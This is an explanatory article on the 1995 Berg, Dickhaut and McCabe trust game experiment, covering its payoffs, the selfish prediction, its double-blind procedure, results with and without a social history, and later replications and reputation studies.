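# Trust, reciprocity and social history in the trust game: the Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe experiment and its use across cultures

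## What is the trust game, and what would purely selfish players do?

The trust game is an economic experiment in which two people play once, without ever learning each other's identity. The sender may pass money to the receiver. The experimenter triples whatever the sender passes, and the receiver then decides how much, if anything, to give back. Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995) introduced the game in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* to see whether people would invest in a stranger without the protection of reputation, a contract or the threat of punishment. It has become one of the most widely used designs in the social sciences for studying trust and cooperation, according to *Trust learning in the repeated trust game*, a December 2025 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies).

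Researchers usually treat the sender's decision as a measure of trust and the receiver's as a measure of trustworthiness. They compare both decisions with what people would do if they cared only about their own money, which can be worked out from the payoffs.

### Rules and payoffs

In the original version each player starts with $10. The sender chooses an amount M between $0 and $10. The receiver gets 3M and returns an amount k, which can be anything from nothing to the whole 3M. The players go home with:

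- sender: 10 − M + k
- receiver: 10 + 3M − k

The two payoffs add up to 20 + 2M. The k cancels out because the receiver's choice only divides money between the two players. Only the sender can increase the total, which grows by two dollars for each dollar sent.

Suppose the sender passes $5. The sender now holds $5 and the receiver $25, the original $10 plus the tripled $15. What happens next is up to the receiver:

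| Receiver returns | Sender ends with | Receiver ends with |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $5 | $25 |
| $5 | $10 | $20 |
| $7.50 | $12.50 | $17.50 |
| $10 | $15 | $15 |

A return of $5 puts the sender back at the starting point and leaves the whole gain with the receiver. A return of $7.50 splits the tripled money down the middle, which still leaves the receiver $5 ahead, because the receiver also kept the original $10. To make the final amounts equal the receiver has to return twice what the sender passed. (The even split of $15 needs an experimenter who allows cents. Jiang, Lunawat and Shapiro (2015), in *The impact of financial histories on individuals and societies*, a replication of the 1995 experiment, write the choices in whole dollars.)

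Senders can lose money on small transfers too. Page and Putterman (2012), in *An Uninterpreted Spatial Version of the Trust Game*, explained the rules to students at Brown University with an example in which the sender passes $2, the receiver gets $6 and returns $1. The sender finishes with $9, a dollar less than at the start, and the receiver finishes with $15.

### The selfish prediction

Game theorists solve a game like this by backward induction. They work out the last decision first, then what an earlier player who foresees it would do.

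The receiver decides last, after the sender's money has arrived. The game will not be repeated, and every dollar returned costs the receiver a dollar, so a receiver who wants only to earn as much as possible keeps everything. This holds whether the sender transferred $1 or $10, so Jiang and colleagues call keeping the money a dominant strategy, meaning one that is best whatever the other player has done.

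If k will be zero, the sender's payoff is 10 − M, which falls by a dollar for each dollar sent, so the sender's best choice is to send nothing. Both players keep their $10. This solution is called a subgame perfect equilibrium, which means that each player's plan is the best available at every point the game could reach, including points it doesn't reach when both players follow their plans.

The outcome is poor even for selfish players. EconPort's *Investment Game*, a page in an online handbook of experimental economics, considers a sender who passes the full $10, leaving the sender with nothing and the receiver with $40. If the receiver then returns between $10 and $30, neither player ends up with less than they started with. Selfish players who reason correctly forgo $20 that they could have shared. Both would benefit from a binding promise to return, say, $20, but the rules give them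 no way to make one.

The prediction for the receiver assumes only that the receiver cares about nothing but getting more money. The prediction for the sender assumes that the sender is also selfish and believes the receiver is. Smith and Wilson (2013), in *Sentiments, Conduct, and Trust in the Laboratory*, add that players must look ahead and reason backwards, meet only once and anonymously, and both know all the payoffs. Removing some of these conditions does not necessarily make players more cooperative. Smith and Wilson report that when players repeat the game and each knows only his or her own payoffs, behaviour converges on the selfish prediction. They think this happens because players who cannot see each other's payoffs cannot tell what a transfer is meant to convey.

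Dropping the sender's belief in a selfish receiver changes the calculation completely. Suppose the sender expects some fraction r of the tripled money to come back, whatever the amount sent. The sender's expected payoff is then 10 − M + 3rM, or

10 + M(3r − 1).

The bracket is zero when r is one third. This is the break-even share, because each dollar sent becomes three and the sender needs one of them back. A selfish sender who does not mind risk should send all $10 when expecting more than a third back and nothing when expecting less. The threshold depends on the multiplier. If the experimenter only doubles the money, the sender needs half of it back to break even, so a receiver who returns 40 percent leaves the sender with a loss instead of the gain they would have made with tripling.

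A sender who passes money may still be selfish, since they may only be expecting repayment. Selfishness is harder to reconcile with a receiver returning money, because the receiver has nothing left to gain. In the 1995 experiment, 55 of the 60 senders passed some money, by EconPort's count, and many receivers returned some. However, Ashraf et al. (2006) point out in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* that senders have lost money on average in many trust games.

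### Two measures, and a trap in the second

Experimenters report the two decisions as proportions. The share sent is the amount sent divided by the sender's endowment, or M/10 in the original game. The share returned is the amount returned divided by the tripled amount received, or k/(3M). If a sender passes $5 and the receiver returns $7.50 of the resulting $15, both shares are 50 percent. If the sender passes nothing, the share returned is undefined, so that pair counts only towards the average share sent.

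The trap comes with averaging. Take two pairs. In one, the sender passes $10, the receiver gets $30 and returns $15, a share of 50 percent. In the other, the sender passes $2, the receiver gets $6 and returns nothing, a share of zero. The average of the two individual shares is 25 percent. But the receivers together got $36 and returned $15, which is 42 percent. The first figure lies below the break-even share and the second lies above it, though the decisions are the same. (The two senders together passed $12 and got $15 back, so as a group they made money.)

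Both calculations are valid, but comparing a figure of one kind with a figure of the other can mislead. The average of individual shares gives every receiver equal weight and describes how a typical receiver behaves. Dividing totals gives more weight to receivers who got more money and shows whether sending paid off for senders as a group. *Cultures of Kindness*, an early version of Johnson and Mislin's survey of trust game experiments, divides the average amount returned by the average amount available to return. *Preferences of adolescents*, a data set on young people in Hungary, averages shares instead. Its participants said how much they would return for every possible transfer from 0 to 1,000 forints in steps of 100, and the resulting shares were averaged, so a transfer of 100 forints counts as much as one of 1,000.

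The denominator can differ as well. *The determinants of trust*, which covers six OECD countries, let receivers give away their own starting money on top of the tripled transfer, so it divided the amount returned by the sum of the two, 3M + 10. A receiver who gets $15 and returns $7.50 has returned 30 percent on that measure and 50 percent on the usual one. The break-even point also varies with the transfer, from 20 percent for a transfer of 5 to 25 percent for a transfer of 10. Comparing the two measures directly would make people in the six-country study seem far less trustworthy than people elsewhere who had behaved identically.

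### Where the game came from

Isoni and Sugden (2018), in *Reciprocity and the Paradox of Trust in psychological game theory*, trace the situation in the trust game to Thomas Hobbes, who in 1651 discussed a prisoner of war released on a promise to send a ransom from home. The captor acts first and has to rely on the captive to pay later. Hobbes thought it rational for the captive to pay, because a reputation for paying is worth having. George Akerlof's 1982 model of work as a partial exchange of gifts describes a similar situation, in which an employer pays more than the job requires and the worker responds with effort that nobody can monitor.

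Economic theorists then reduced the problem to a single yes-or-no choice on each side. David Kreps's trust game of 1990 is the best-known case. Arce explains in *Taking corporate culture seriously* that it has only one subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the players fail to realise the gains from mutual trust. EconPort's *Trust Game* gives a version with money, in which each player starts with $5. The first player either keeps the $5, which ends the game, or passes all of it to the second player, and the experimenter triples it. The second player then either keeps everything, leaving the first with $0 and the second with $20, or returns $7.50, leaving them with $7.50 and $12.50. Selfish players stop at $5 each, by the same backward reasoning as before. The yes-or-no form cannot measure degrees of trust, since a hesitant sender and a confident one may both pass the money. Johnson and Mislin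 left such experiments out of their survey for that reason.

Much of the economic writing of the period treated trust as a calculation, in which one person correctly judges that another has good reason to behave well. Dasgupta, in *Trust as a Commodity*, treats reputation as a capital asset and shows that dishonest people may also invest in it, and act honestly while they do. This account of trust is odd because, as James (2001) points out in *The Trust Paradox*, someone who relies on another person because incentives make that person behave well is no longer exposed to exploitation, and that exposure is what made it a case of trust.

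Camilotto (2026), in *The Trust Game*, a history of the design, presents the 1995 experiment as a challenge to this calculating view. The experimenters removed the factors that were supposed to produce trust, above all reputation, and looked at whether any trust remained. EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* quotes one of their research questions, which was whether trust is a "primitive" in economic models of behaviour, meaning a basic element that has to be assumed because it does not follow from anything else.

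Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe called their design the investment game, as Johnson and Mislin note, and "trust game" caught on later. EconPort still uses "investment game" for the version with a free choice of amounts and "trust game" for the yes-or-no version, so "trust game" can refer to different experiments in different papers. The newer name also implies that the sender is motivated by trust, whereas "investment" suggests putting money at risk for a return. Camilotto finds that economists later used the game in two ways, some mainly as a measuring instrument and others mainly to test theories of behaviour.

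### Trust, trustworthiness and reciprocity

In this literature, trust means making oneself vulnerable to another person in the expectation that the person will repay. Trustworthiness means repaying that trust, whatever the motive. One motive is reciprocity, where the receiver returns money because the sender was kind or trusting. Another is a dislike of inequality. After a transfer of $5, the receiver holds $25 and the sender $5, and a receiver who dislikes inequality might return $10 for that reason alone.

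The simpler dictator game, in which one person divides money and the other has no decision to make, helps separate these motives. A purely selfish dictator gives nothing. The other person cannot repay or retaliate, so a dictator who does give cannot be seeking repayment. To make a comparison for the trust game's receiver, an experimenter gives one person $25 and another $5, with no prior move by anybody, and lets the richer one give money away. Someone who would return money in the trust game but keep it all in the matching dictator game shows reciprocity, EconPort (2006) reasons, because the only difference is the sender's decision to trust. The same comparison works for senders. Someone who would pass money to a stranger unable to send any back is being generous, so the transfer is weak evidence of trust.

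The word "reciprocity" covers two ideas. The more familiar one is that people repay kindness with kindness and unkindness with unkindness, as in the model of fairness that the economist Matthew Rabin published in 1993. Isoni and Sugden show that in this model, trust followed by repayment cannot be an equilibrium of the trust game. Take a version where the sender either passes the money or holds back, which leaves both players with 0. If the sender passes the money, the receiver can either keep it, so that the sender loses 1 and the receiver gains 3, or return enough for each to gain 1. A sender who is certain that the receiver will return money is choosing between 0 for both and 1 for both. Passing the money then involves no sacrifice of the sender's interests to the receiver's, so in Rabin's model it is neither kind nor unkind. The receiver has no kindness to repay and keeps the money, so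 the sender's belief is wrong, whereas an equilibrium requires correct beliefs.

Isoni and Sugden call this the Paradox of Trust, and they do not think the psychology behind it is far-fetched. They imagine a worker who gets a generous wage, concludes that the employer was only buying extra effort, and sees no reason to supply it. Rabin conceded that cooperation seemed plausible in such a game and that his model left out a desire to reward trust. To resolve the paradox, Isoni and Sugden treat reciprocity as cooperation, in which people do their part in an arrangement that benefits everyone, provided the others do theirs. On this view, the receiver can repay a sender who hoped to profit.

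## What did Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe do, and what did they find?

The 1995 experiment had two treatments. In the first, called "no history", 32 pairs of undergraduates at the University of Minnesota played the trust game once, knowing nothing about how anyone else had played it. In the second, new pairs first read a report of how those 32 pairs had played. Jiang and colleagues note that other researchers have repeated the no-history treatment far more often than the second. The no-history treatment is also the main evidence for the claim that people will trust and repay strangers when nothing obliges them to.

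### Two rooms, envelopes and keys

The experimenters wanted nobody, themselves included, to be able to link a decision to a person. Economists call this a double-blind procedure, and in 1995 it took a good deal of walking about with envelopes. Jiang and colleagues, who followed the same procedure in their replication, set out the steps:

1. Students report at random to Room A (the senders) or Room B (the receivers). The experimenters pick one student in each room at random to act as monitor. The monitors check that the experimenters keep to the instructions, and they carry the envelopes.
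2. An experimenter in each room reads the instructions aloud.
3. The senders go one at a time to a private area, where each gets an envelope containing $10. The sender pockets whatever he or she wants to keep, leaves the rest in the envelope, and also pockets a marked key.
4. Room A's monitor takes the envelopes to a recorder in the hallway, who writes down each amount and triples it.
5. Room B's monitor brings the envelopes to the receivers. They too go one at a time to a private area, get an envelope at random, pocket what they want and leave the rest inside. Then they leave the building.
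6. The recorder notes what has come back, and Room A's monitor puts the envelopes into lettered mailboxes.
7. The senders go one at a time to a third room, open the mailbox that matches their key, take out the money and drop the key in a box.

The recorder might learn that envelope F went out with $5 and came back with $7, but not who held key F.

The replication changed only the pool of participants and the source of the senders' money. In 1995 the $10 that a sender could pass on was the show-up fee, so a sender who passed all of it and got nothing back went home with nothing. Jiang and colleagues gave their senders a separate $10. Senders still behaved much the same. In the sessions without a history, nine senders in Montreal passed $4.67 on average and nine in Irvine, California, passed about $5.

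### What the procedure rules out

People often repay someone because they hope to deal with that person again, or because others will hear about it if they don't. In the experiment, each pair interacted only once, envelopes were assigned at random, and neither player learned who the other was, so a receiver could keep everything without losing future business.

The players also could not make contracts. They sat in separate rooms with only an envelope of money passing between them, so a receiver could not promise anything in advance. Page and Putterman, whose version also used envelopes, warned students that any stray mark on the paperwork might cost them their payment. Their experimenters checked the envelopes for messages before passing them on.

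A sender could not punish a receiver who sent back an empty envelope, because the receiver moved last and the sender did not know who the receiver was.

The keys and mailboxes prevent the experimenter from finding out who did what, so a student gains nothing by trying to make a good impression. Without them, students may act generously because a professor is watching, or because they guess that the professor hopes to see generosity. In *On the Nature of Reciprocal Motives*, Cox and Deck used such procedures to test whether people have internalised a norm of repaying kindness or need an onlooker to enforce it. They found that reciprocity did depend on the procedure.

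However, anonymity cannot remove every hint about what the experimenter expects. Page and Putterman suggest that so much secrecy in the original experiment might itself have led students to think that selfishness was acceptable, or even that the experimenters wanted it. They also suggest that the words "sending" and "sending back" in the instructions may have put the idea of repayment into people's heads.

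To test the second doubt, they built a version without those words. One player chose a horizontal line on a diagram, the other chose a dot on that line, and each earned a dollar for every grid square between the dot and his or her own side. The possible payments matched those of the trust game. With about 32 pairs playing each version, reciprocity was roughly as common with the diagram as with the words. But 11 senders made the selfish choice in the diagram version, compared with two in the worded version, and 12 made the choice equivalent to sending all $10, compared with 19. So the original wording probably did not create the receivers' willingness to repay, but it may have encouraged senders. Even that is uncertain, because the diagram may also have made the selfish reasoning easier to see.

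### What the 32 pairs did

Only two of the 32 senders followed the selfish prediction and sent nothing. The average amount sent was $5.16, and EconPort gives the full distribution:

| Amount sent | $0 | $1 | $2 | $3 | $4 | $5 | $6 | $7 | $8 | $9 | $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of senders | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

The students may have shared a willingness to send something, but they differed widely in how much they sent. Fewer than one in five chose the most popular amount, $5. Jiang and colleagues measure this spread with entropy, a quantity from information theory. If a fraction p of senders choose a given amount, the entropy is the sum of −p log₂ p over all the amounts. It is zero when everyone sends the same amount, as the selfish prediction implies, and 3.46 when senders are spread evenly over the eleven possible amounts. They calculate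 3.141 for the 1995 senders (the counts in the table give the same figure), which is about what it would be if nine amounts had been equally popular.

Receivers returned $4.66 on average, so senders ended up about 50 cents worse off than if they had kept their money. (EconPort prints $4.56, which must be a slip. The same page reports the loss of 50 cents, and also an average payback of $6.46 in the second treatment, which it describes as $1.80 higher. Both point to $4.66. The page also says that subjects "returned" $15.48 on average, but that is three times $5.16, the amount receivers got.)

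The receivers were sharply divided, which the average does not show. Two senders passed nothing and two passed only $1. Of the 28 receivers paired with the other senders, 12 returned nothing or $1, while 12 by EconPort's count, or 11 by Cox and Deck's, returned more than the sender had passed.

Few receivers returned close to the average payback of $4.66. Over 32 pairs, that average comes to a total of $149. The twelve receivers who returned $0 or $1 contributed at most $12, and the two who held only $3 each contributed at most $6. The remaining 16 therefore returned at least $131, or more than $8 each on average.

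### Why sending lost money although many receivers repaid

Senders as a group got back 30 percent of the tripled money, less than the third they needed to break even. Senders can lose money overall even when many receivers are fairly generous, because those receivers have to make up for the ones who return nothing. If 12 of 28 receivers return nothing, and both groups received similar amounts, the other 16 would have to return 58 percent of what they got, more than an even split, for senders to break even.

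The results also varied with the amount. Senders who passed $5 got back $7.17 on average, close to half of the tripled $15, and senders who passed $10 got back $10.20. Multiplying these averages by the number of senders shows where the money went:

| Amount sent | Senders | Total sent | Total returned | Share of the tripled money returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 6 | $30 | $43 | 48% |
| $10 | 5 | $50 | $51 | 34% |
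| Other amounts above zero | 19 | $85 | $55 | 22% |
| All | 30 | $165 | $149 | 30% |

The six people who passed $5 made a total of $13, the five who passed $10 made a total of $1, and the other 19 lost a total of $30. Perhaps receivers respond to a transfer of exactly half, or of everything, because it looks like a clearer gesture than a transfer of $3 or $7. But these groups are small, and two more generous receivers could have wiped out the overall loss of $16.

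On average, senders seem to have gained or lost little by trusting. Ashraf et al. quote the economist Colin Camerer's survey of such games, which describes a return to trust of around zero as a fairly robust result. They add that if senders saw the transfer purely as an investment under uncertainty, then senders must be people who keep making bad investments. Those who sent money must have expected a return of more than 30 percent, or wanted something besides money.

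### Separate readings of trust and trustworthiness

Trust and trustworthiness are hard to tell apart outside the laboratory. A lender who gets repaid may have trusted a stranger, or may have picked a borrower known to be honest. In the trust game, the sender commits money before knowing what the receiver will do, while the receiver decides knowing what the sender has done. Because the envelopes go to receivers at random, trusting senders cannot seek out honest partners, and two receivers who both get $15 face the same choice whoever sent it.

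The receiver's decision is easier to interpret than the sender's because it shows how much money a person will give up for the sender when they could safely keep it. The sender's decision depends on what the sender expects the receiver to do, but also on the sender's attitudes to risk and to the receiver's welfare. However, the 1995 experiment could not separate reciprocity from altruism or a dislike of inequality as the receiver's motive, because in both treatments every receiver was responding to a sender who had chosen freely.

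Nor do all receivers face the same test. One with $3 to divide has a much smaller temptation to resist than one with $30.

### Trust as a "primitive"

Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe asked whether trust is a primitive, something that economic models have to assume. If people trust each other only because of reputation, contracts and punishment, then a model that includes those three will produce trust without assuming it, and trust should disappear without them. The experiment removed all three, and 30 of 32 senders still passed money.

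Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe conclude in their abstract that reciprocity exists "as a basic element of human behavior" and that people take it into account when they trust an anonymous counterpart. On this view, some people are disposed to repay trust, and others risk sending money because they know this. Trust would then follow from a belief about reciprocity, and reciprocity would be the better candidate for a basic trait. The senders' loss of 50 cents counts somewhat against this account but does not refute it. Senders may have been right that many receivers repay but a little too optimistic about how many.

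The argument works by elimination, so its strength depends on which other explanations the design rules out. The design removes the rewards of a good reputation, but not the habits of people who have spent their lives in places where reputation matters. A student who repays strangers automatically might do so in Room B without considering that nobody will ever know. The experiment shows that trust can exist when supports such as reputation are absent, but not whether it could have developed without them.

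Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe connected their result to earlier games about punishment. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and the other either accepts the division or vetoes it, which leaves both with nothing. Responders often give up money to veto a low offer. In the passage of the 1995 paper that Smith and Wilson quote, the experimenters conclude that people will pay to reward appropriate behaviour as well as to punish inappropriate behaviour, and that others anticipate both. They thought this mattered for explaining how institutions develop. Supporters of the idea drew on evolutionary psychology, which proposes that humans have specialised mental abilities for reading intentions and detecting cheats.

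Smith and Wilson also describe a later extension that Dickhaut helped start. One player could pass money to a second, who could pass money to a third, and the experimenters tripled the amount passed at each step. The third player could then return money to the second, and the second to the first. Players showed the same broad pattern of trust and repayment, even though the first player now depended on two strangers.

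### Vernon Smith's explanation from Adam Smith

Vernon Smith, who shared the 2002 Nobel prize in economics for his work on laboratory experiments, assessed the 1995 study in 2020. He calls the procedure a methodological contribution in its own right. He thinks the model in which people maximise their own reward "fails decisively" here, but he is also dissatisfied with both of the usual replacements, reciprocity and social preferences.

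Theories of social preferences assume that people still maximise something, but that they care about the other player's money as well as their own. In *Adam Smith, Scientist and Evolutionist* (AdamSmithWorks, 2019), Vernon Smith objects that people can act with regard for others in experiments without having a taste for other people's payoffs. Such a taste would be enough to produce the behaviour, but other things could produce it too. He complains that economists mostly tested social preferences against pure selfishness, which was bound to do worse, and seldom against other explanations of considerate behaviour. Smith and Wilson add that changing the players' apparent intentions, or the context, has generally affected choices more than changing the payoffs. This is hard to explain with a theory based only on how much money each player ends up with.

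His alternative comes from Adam Smith's *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759). The central proposition is that an action deserves reward only if it tends to benefit someone and is meant to, because only such actions arouse gratitude. On this account, both players in the trust game know that everybody prefers more money to less, so both can see who gains and who loses from each move. The receiver sees that the sender could have kept $10 safely but chose to be vulnerable, and so infers a good intention, feels grateful and has an impulse to reward the sender. The sender has some reason to expect this because he or she can imagine being in the receiver's place.

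Self-interest no longer determines what people do in the theory, but it lets them work out what other people's actions mean, since giving up money would convey nothing if nobody wanted money. This role fits the observation that players who cannot see each other's payoffs drift towards the selfish outcome.

As evidence, the AdamSmithWorks essay describes a yes-or-no version of the game played by 24 pairs. The first player could end the game with $10 each or pass the decision to the second player, who could either take $25 and leave $15 for the first player or take all $40. Twelve first players passed, and nine of the twelve second players shared. First players who passed therefore earned $11.25 on average, more than the $10 they would have received by ending the game. Because chance decided who played which role, Vernon Smith infers that about 75 percent of first players would presumably have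 shared if they had been second players. Only 50 percent passed, so he estimates that 25 percent of first players held back because they could not be sure of meeting someone like themselves. That estimate is very rough because there were only twelve second players. Some people who would share may also dislike taking risks, whoever their partner is. Cox and Deck report that their own results from a yes-or-no trust game differed from the earlier data.

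The 1995 results do not seem to favour gratitude over reciprocity, since both predict that receivers will reward a sender who trusted them. The two accounts differ more clearly on unkindness. Adam Smith held that nobody can demand a kindness, so a person who merely fails to offer one deserves no punishment. In his view, a sender who keeps the $10 should provoke no resentment, whereas a simple rule of returning like for like might allow some. Vernon Smith and Bart Wilson later designed new trust games around predictions like this.

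The gratitude account also requires the receiver to see the transfer as kind, which is the difficulty behind Isoni and Sugden's Paradox of Trust. Vernon Smith considers the kindness obvious, because the sender acts freely and accepts a risk. If gratitude grew with the sender's risk, the people who passed all $10 should have got back the largest share. They got back 34 percent of the tripled money, while those who passed $5 got back 48 percent. But only five people passed $10, too few to be strong evidence against the theory, and the payback on $10 was higher, at $13.17 (44 percent), among players who had first read about these results.

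## Does it matter if players know how earlier players behaved?

In their second treatment, Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe kept the rooms, envelopes and keys, but gave 28 new pairs a report with their instructions summarising the decisions of the 32 pairs who had played without one. They called this report a "social history", though it described only how one group of students had played the game. Testing whether a region's past still affects trust there requires evidence from outside the laboratory.

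### Reasons to expect more trust, or less

The report showed that senders had lost 50 cents on average and that many receivers had kept nearly everything, but also that people who passed $5 or $10 had made a profit on average. EconPort quotes the experimenters' predictions that this information could either increase or decrease trust.

Some of the original senders may not have noticed that a receiver always earns more by keeping the money. New senders who read about receivers keeping it might send less, or they might see the profits on $5 and $10 and choose one of those amounts. Receivers might find it more acceptable to keep the money once they knew others had, or they might want to match what others had repaid on $5 and $10.

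The experimenters allowed for both a rise and a fall in the averages, so a change in either direction could hardly have contradicted them. The prediction that more senders would choose $5 and $10 is easier to test because it names specific amounts.

The report does not alter receivers' incentives, so any effect on them needs another explanation. The experimenters drew on the sociologist James Coleman, who in 1990 defined a norm as other people's right to use sanctions or rewards to control what an individual does. People can also internalise a norm and follow it when nobody is enforcing it, and are more likely to do so if they identify with the group. The earlier players were all students at the same university, and a report on how they had used trust might strengthen new players' identification with that group and any inclination they already had to trust. The design already ruled out sanctions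 and reputation, so the experimenters could focus on internalised norms.

### What the 28 pairs did

Senders passed only slightly more than before, but receivers returned a good deal more:

| | No history | Social history |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 32 | 28 |
| Average sent | $5.16 | $5.36 |
| Average payback | $4.66 | $6.46 |
| Sender's average net return | −$0.50 | +$1.10 |
| Share of all tripled money returned | 30% | 40% |
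| Senders who passed nothing | 2 | 3 |
| Receivers who returned $0 or $1* | 12 of 28 | 6 of 24 |
| Receivers who returned more than the sender had passed* | 12 of 28 | 13 of 24 |

*Counting only receivers whose partner had passed more than $1.

The 40 percent is the total paid back divided by the total after tripling. The 28 senders passed an average of $5.36, or $150 in all, which the experimenters tripled to $450. The 28 paybacks averaged $6.46, or $181 in all. Senders as a group had previously received less than the one third they needed to break even, but this time they received more.

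The rise in the amount sent was not statistically significant. The rise in payback was significant only at the 10 percent level, so a difference that large would appear about one time in ten if the report had no effect, whereas economists usually use a threshold of one in twenty. The link between the amounts sent and returned did become significantly stronger. Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe chose this result for their abstract, where they write that the history identifies conditions that strengthen the relationship between trust and reciprocity.

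EconPort's averages make it possible to see where the improvement came from. Senders who passed $5 got back $7.14 on average, and senders who passed $10 got back $13.17. If receivers returned whole dollars, those averages fit seven people passing $5 and six passing $10, which agrees with EconPort's remark that these two amounts now made up about half of the choices. The rest follows by subtraction:

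| Amount sent | Senders | Total sent | Total returned | Share returned | Share returned without a history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 7 | $35 | $50 | 48% | 48% |
| $10 | 6 | $60 | $79 | 44% | 34% |
| Other amounts above zero | 12 | $55 | $52 | 32% | 22% |

Receivers treated a transfer of $5 exactly as they had in the first treatment. They were more generous with $10, which partly explains why the amounts sent and returned were more strongly linked. Senders who passed $10 instead of $5 now got back about $6 more, compared with $3 more in the first treatment. Receivers were also more generous with the other amounts, about which the experimenters had made no prediction. Senders who chose those amounts lost $30 in total in the first treatment and only $3 in this one.

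As predicted, a larger share of senders chose the popular amounts, $5 and $10, but the increase was small. Thirteen of 28 senders chose one of them, compared with 11 of 32 before. At the earlier rate, nine or ten would have done so, a difference of three or four people.

### How much the result can support

The groups are small enough for one player to change the average. If one of the six receivers who held $30 had returned $18 less, the average payback on $10 would have been the same as in the first treatment.

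All 28 pairs also read the same report, so the treatment tests only one history, and adding more pairs would not have solved this problem. That history happened to include profits at two round, memorable amounts. If two or three of the original receivers had kept more after a $10 transfer, the next group would have read that passing everything loses money, and it might have behaved quite differently.

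Even if the effect is real, its cause is uncertain. Senders who read the report learn what receivers tend to return, which could change how much they expect back. They also learn what other senders did, which could change their idea of what a sender ought to do. The experimenters did not ask players what they expected, so they could not distinguish between these explanations.

Receivers move last and have no further behaviour to predict, which makes a norm the more natural explanation for their higher paybacks. But gratitude could also explain them. A sender who passes $10 after reading that many receivers kept the money is knowingly taking a risk, and a receiver who has read the same report can see that. The receiver might repay more out of gratitude for that risk, without having absorbed any norm from the earlier group.

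### Repeating the treatment

Ortmann, Fitzgerald and Boeing (2000), in *Trust, Reciprocity, and Social History: A Re-examination*, tested whether senders simply hadn't thought the game through. They gave some players a questionnaire that prompted them to reason about what receivers were likely to do. They also showed some players the history only in tables, as in 1995, and others in tables with graphs of the proportions that receivers had returned. To the researchers' surprise, none of the variations reduced the amount sent, and they could not replicate earlier results that had suggested a reduction.

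This is good evidence that sending does not depend on confusion or on one way of presenting the history. FORRT, a project on reproducible research, lists the study as a successful replication in its replication atlas. However, the robust result is about senders, whereas the main change in 1995 was among receivers. Jiang and colleagues note that researchers still had to test whether prompts and graphs affect the amounts returned. Although senders kept sending money, Ashraf et al. list the study among those in which senders lost money on average.

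Jiang and colleagues extended the idea of a history by letting it accumulate over successive groups. They ran five sessions in Montreal in 2007 and five in Irvine in 2015, each planned for nine pairs. The first group at each site played without a history, and every later group read a report on the group immediately before it. The researchers expected behaviour to become more uniform from one group to the next, as players picked up a norm from their predecessors.

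They measured uniformity by entropy, which is lower when there is less spread. A fair coin, for example, has an entropy of 1, because each side has probability 0.5 and contributes −0.5 × log₂ 0.5 = 0.5. A coin that lands heads three times in four is more predictable, so its entropy is lower, at 0.81, with 0.31 from heads and 0.5 from tails.

In the 1995 data, entropy falls from 3.141 to 2.876 for the amounts sent, roughly equivalent to going from nine equally popular amounts to seven. It falls from 3.086 to 2.709 for the shares returned, and both drops are statistically significant. The drop for the combined choices of each pair, from 4.688 to 4.227, is only marginally significant. Part of this drop comes from having fewer pairs, because entropy can reach at most 5 with 32 pairs and 4.81 with 28.

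In the new sessions, the two sites went in opposite directions. (The averages in the article's text do not always agree with its pair-by-pair records, from which these figures follow. One Montreal pair is missing from session 5.)

| Session | Montreal: average sent | Montreal: share of tripled money returned | Irvine: average sent | Irvine: share of tripled money returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no history) | $4.67 | 24% | $5.22 | 30% |
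| 2 | $5.00 | 38% | $2.67 | 26% |
| 3 | $4.56 | 44% | $3.00 | 11% |
| 4 | $6.00 | 41% | $2.56 | 33% |
| 5 | $7.00 | 45% | $4.11 | 23% |

Sending money was profitable in every Montreal session with a history but never in Irvine, though senders there broke exactly even in session 4. Between sessions 1 and 2, the direct repeat of the 1995 comparison, neither the amount sent nor the amount returned changed significantly at either site.

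More uniform behavior did not reliably mean more cooperation. Montreal's senders became more alike, with entropy falling from 2.503 to 1.406 by session 5, when four of the eight passed $5 and three passed $10. But its receivers became less alike, because four of the seven who got money in session 1 returned nothing, while later receivers returned a variety of larger shares. In Irvine, the receivers became more alike and less generous. By session 5, four of the seven who received money returned exactly what the sender had passed, leaving the sender with no gain. This may be the beginning of a norm, but not the one the experimenters had in mind.

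Jiang and colleagues suggest that a group may become more trustworthy after reading about trustworthy receivers and less trustworthy after reading about selfish ones. Their own results fit this poorly. In the first sessions, senders lost $12 in total in Montreal and $5 in Irvine. Of the eight Irvine receivers with money to divide, only one returned nothing, though three returned just $1. Montreal's second group therefore read the more discouraging report, yet it passed nearly twice as much as Irvine's second group.

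The contrast could be explained equally well by the reports, by differences between the people recruited, or by chance. Each site had a single chain of groups, so one unusual session of nine pairs would affect the next group's report. Separating the effect of the history from chance would require many chains that all start from the same report.

### A group's history and a partner's record

A sender can learn from a report on earlier players that perhaps half of receivers repay, but not whether this receiver will. A record of the receiver's own past choices is far more useful to the sender. It also changes the receiver's incentives, because a receiver who keeps the money now may get nothing from later senders.

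Charness, Du and Yang (2011), in *Trust and trustworthiness reputations in an investment game*, compared two kinds of record of players' past behaviour. Players could be senders in some rounds and receivers in others. In one treatment, senders could see how often the receiver had repaid others. In another, they could see how often the receiver had trusted others as a sender. The baseline had no records.

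Records of repayment raised trust far above the baseline, as in earlier studies. Records of trusting produced the same overall increase, which the researchers had not expected. A record of trusting is at best indirect evidence of how a receiver will behave, because it doesn't show whether they repay. One explanation is that senders take it as a sign of a trustworthy character. Another is indirect reciprocity, in which a third party rewards a person for having been kind to someone else. Charness and colleagues think that senders first treated trust as a sign of trustworthiness and that indirect reciprocity became more important later. Players kept investing in a reputation for trusting even though the immediate return was poor.

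Charness and colleagues describe an experiment by Bohnet and Huck in which players spent ten rounds with the same partner, with new partners whose records they could see, or with new partners without records. Repayment was most common with a fixed partner, slightly less common with records and much less common without them. All players then went through ten more rounds with changing partners and no records. Receivers who had started with a fixed partner were still more trustworthy, although they no longer had a reputation to protect.

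*Trust learning in the repeated trust game*, the meta-analysis of studies in which players meet the same partner several times, combines 68 studies with over 8,000 participants. It, too, found that first-hand experience mattered most, as the partner's rate of repayment had by far the largest influence on how players learned to trust. Information given in advance could also affect learning, but only when it concerned the partner's trustworthiness or morality.

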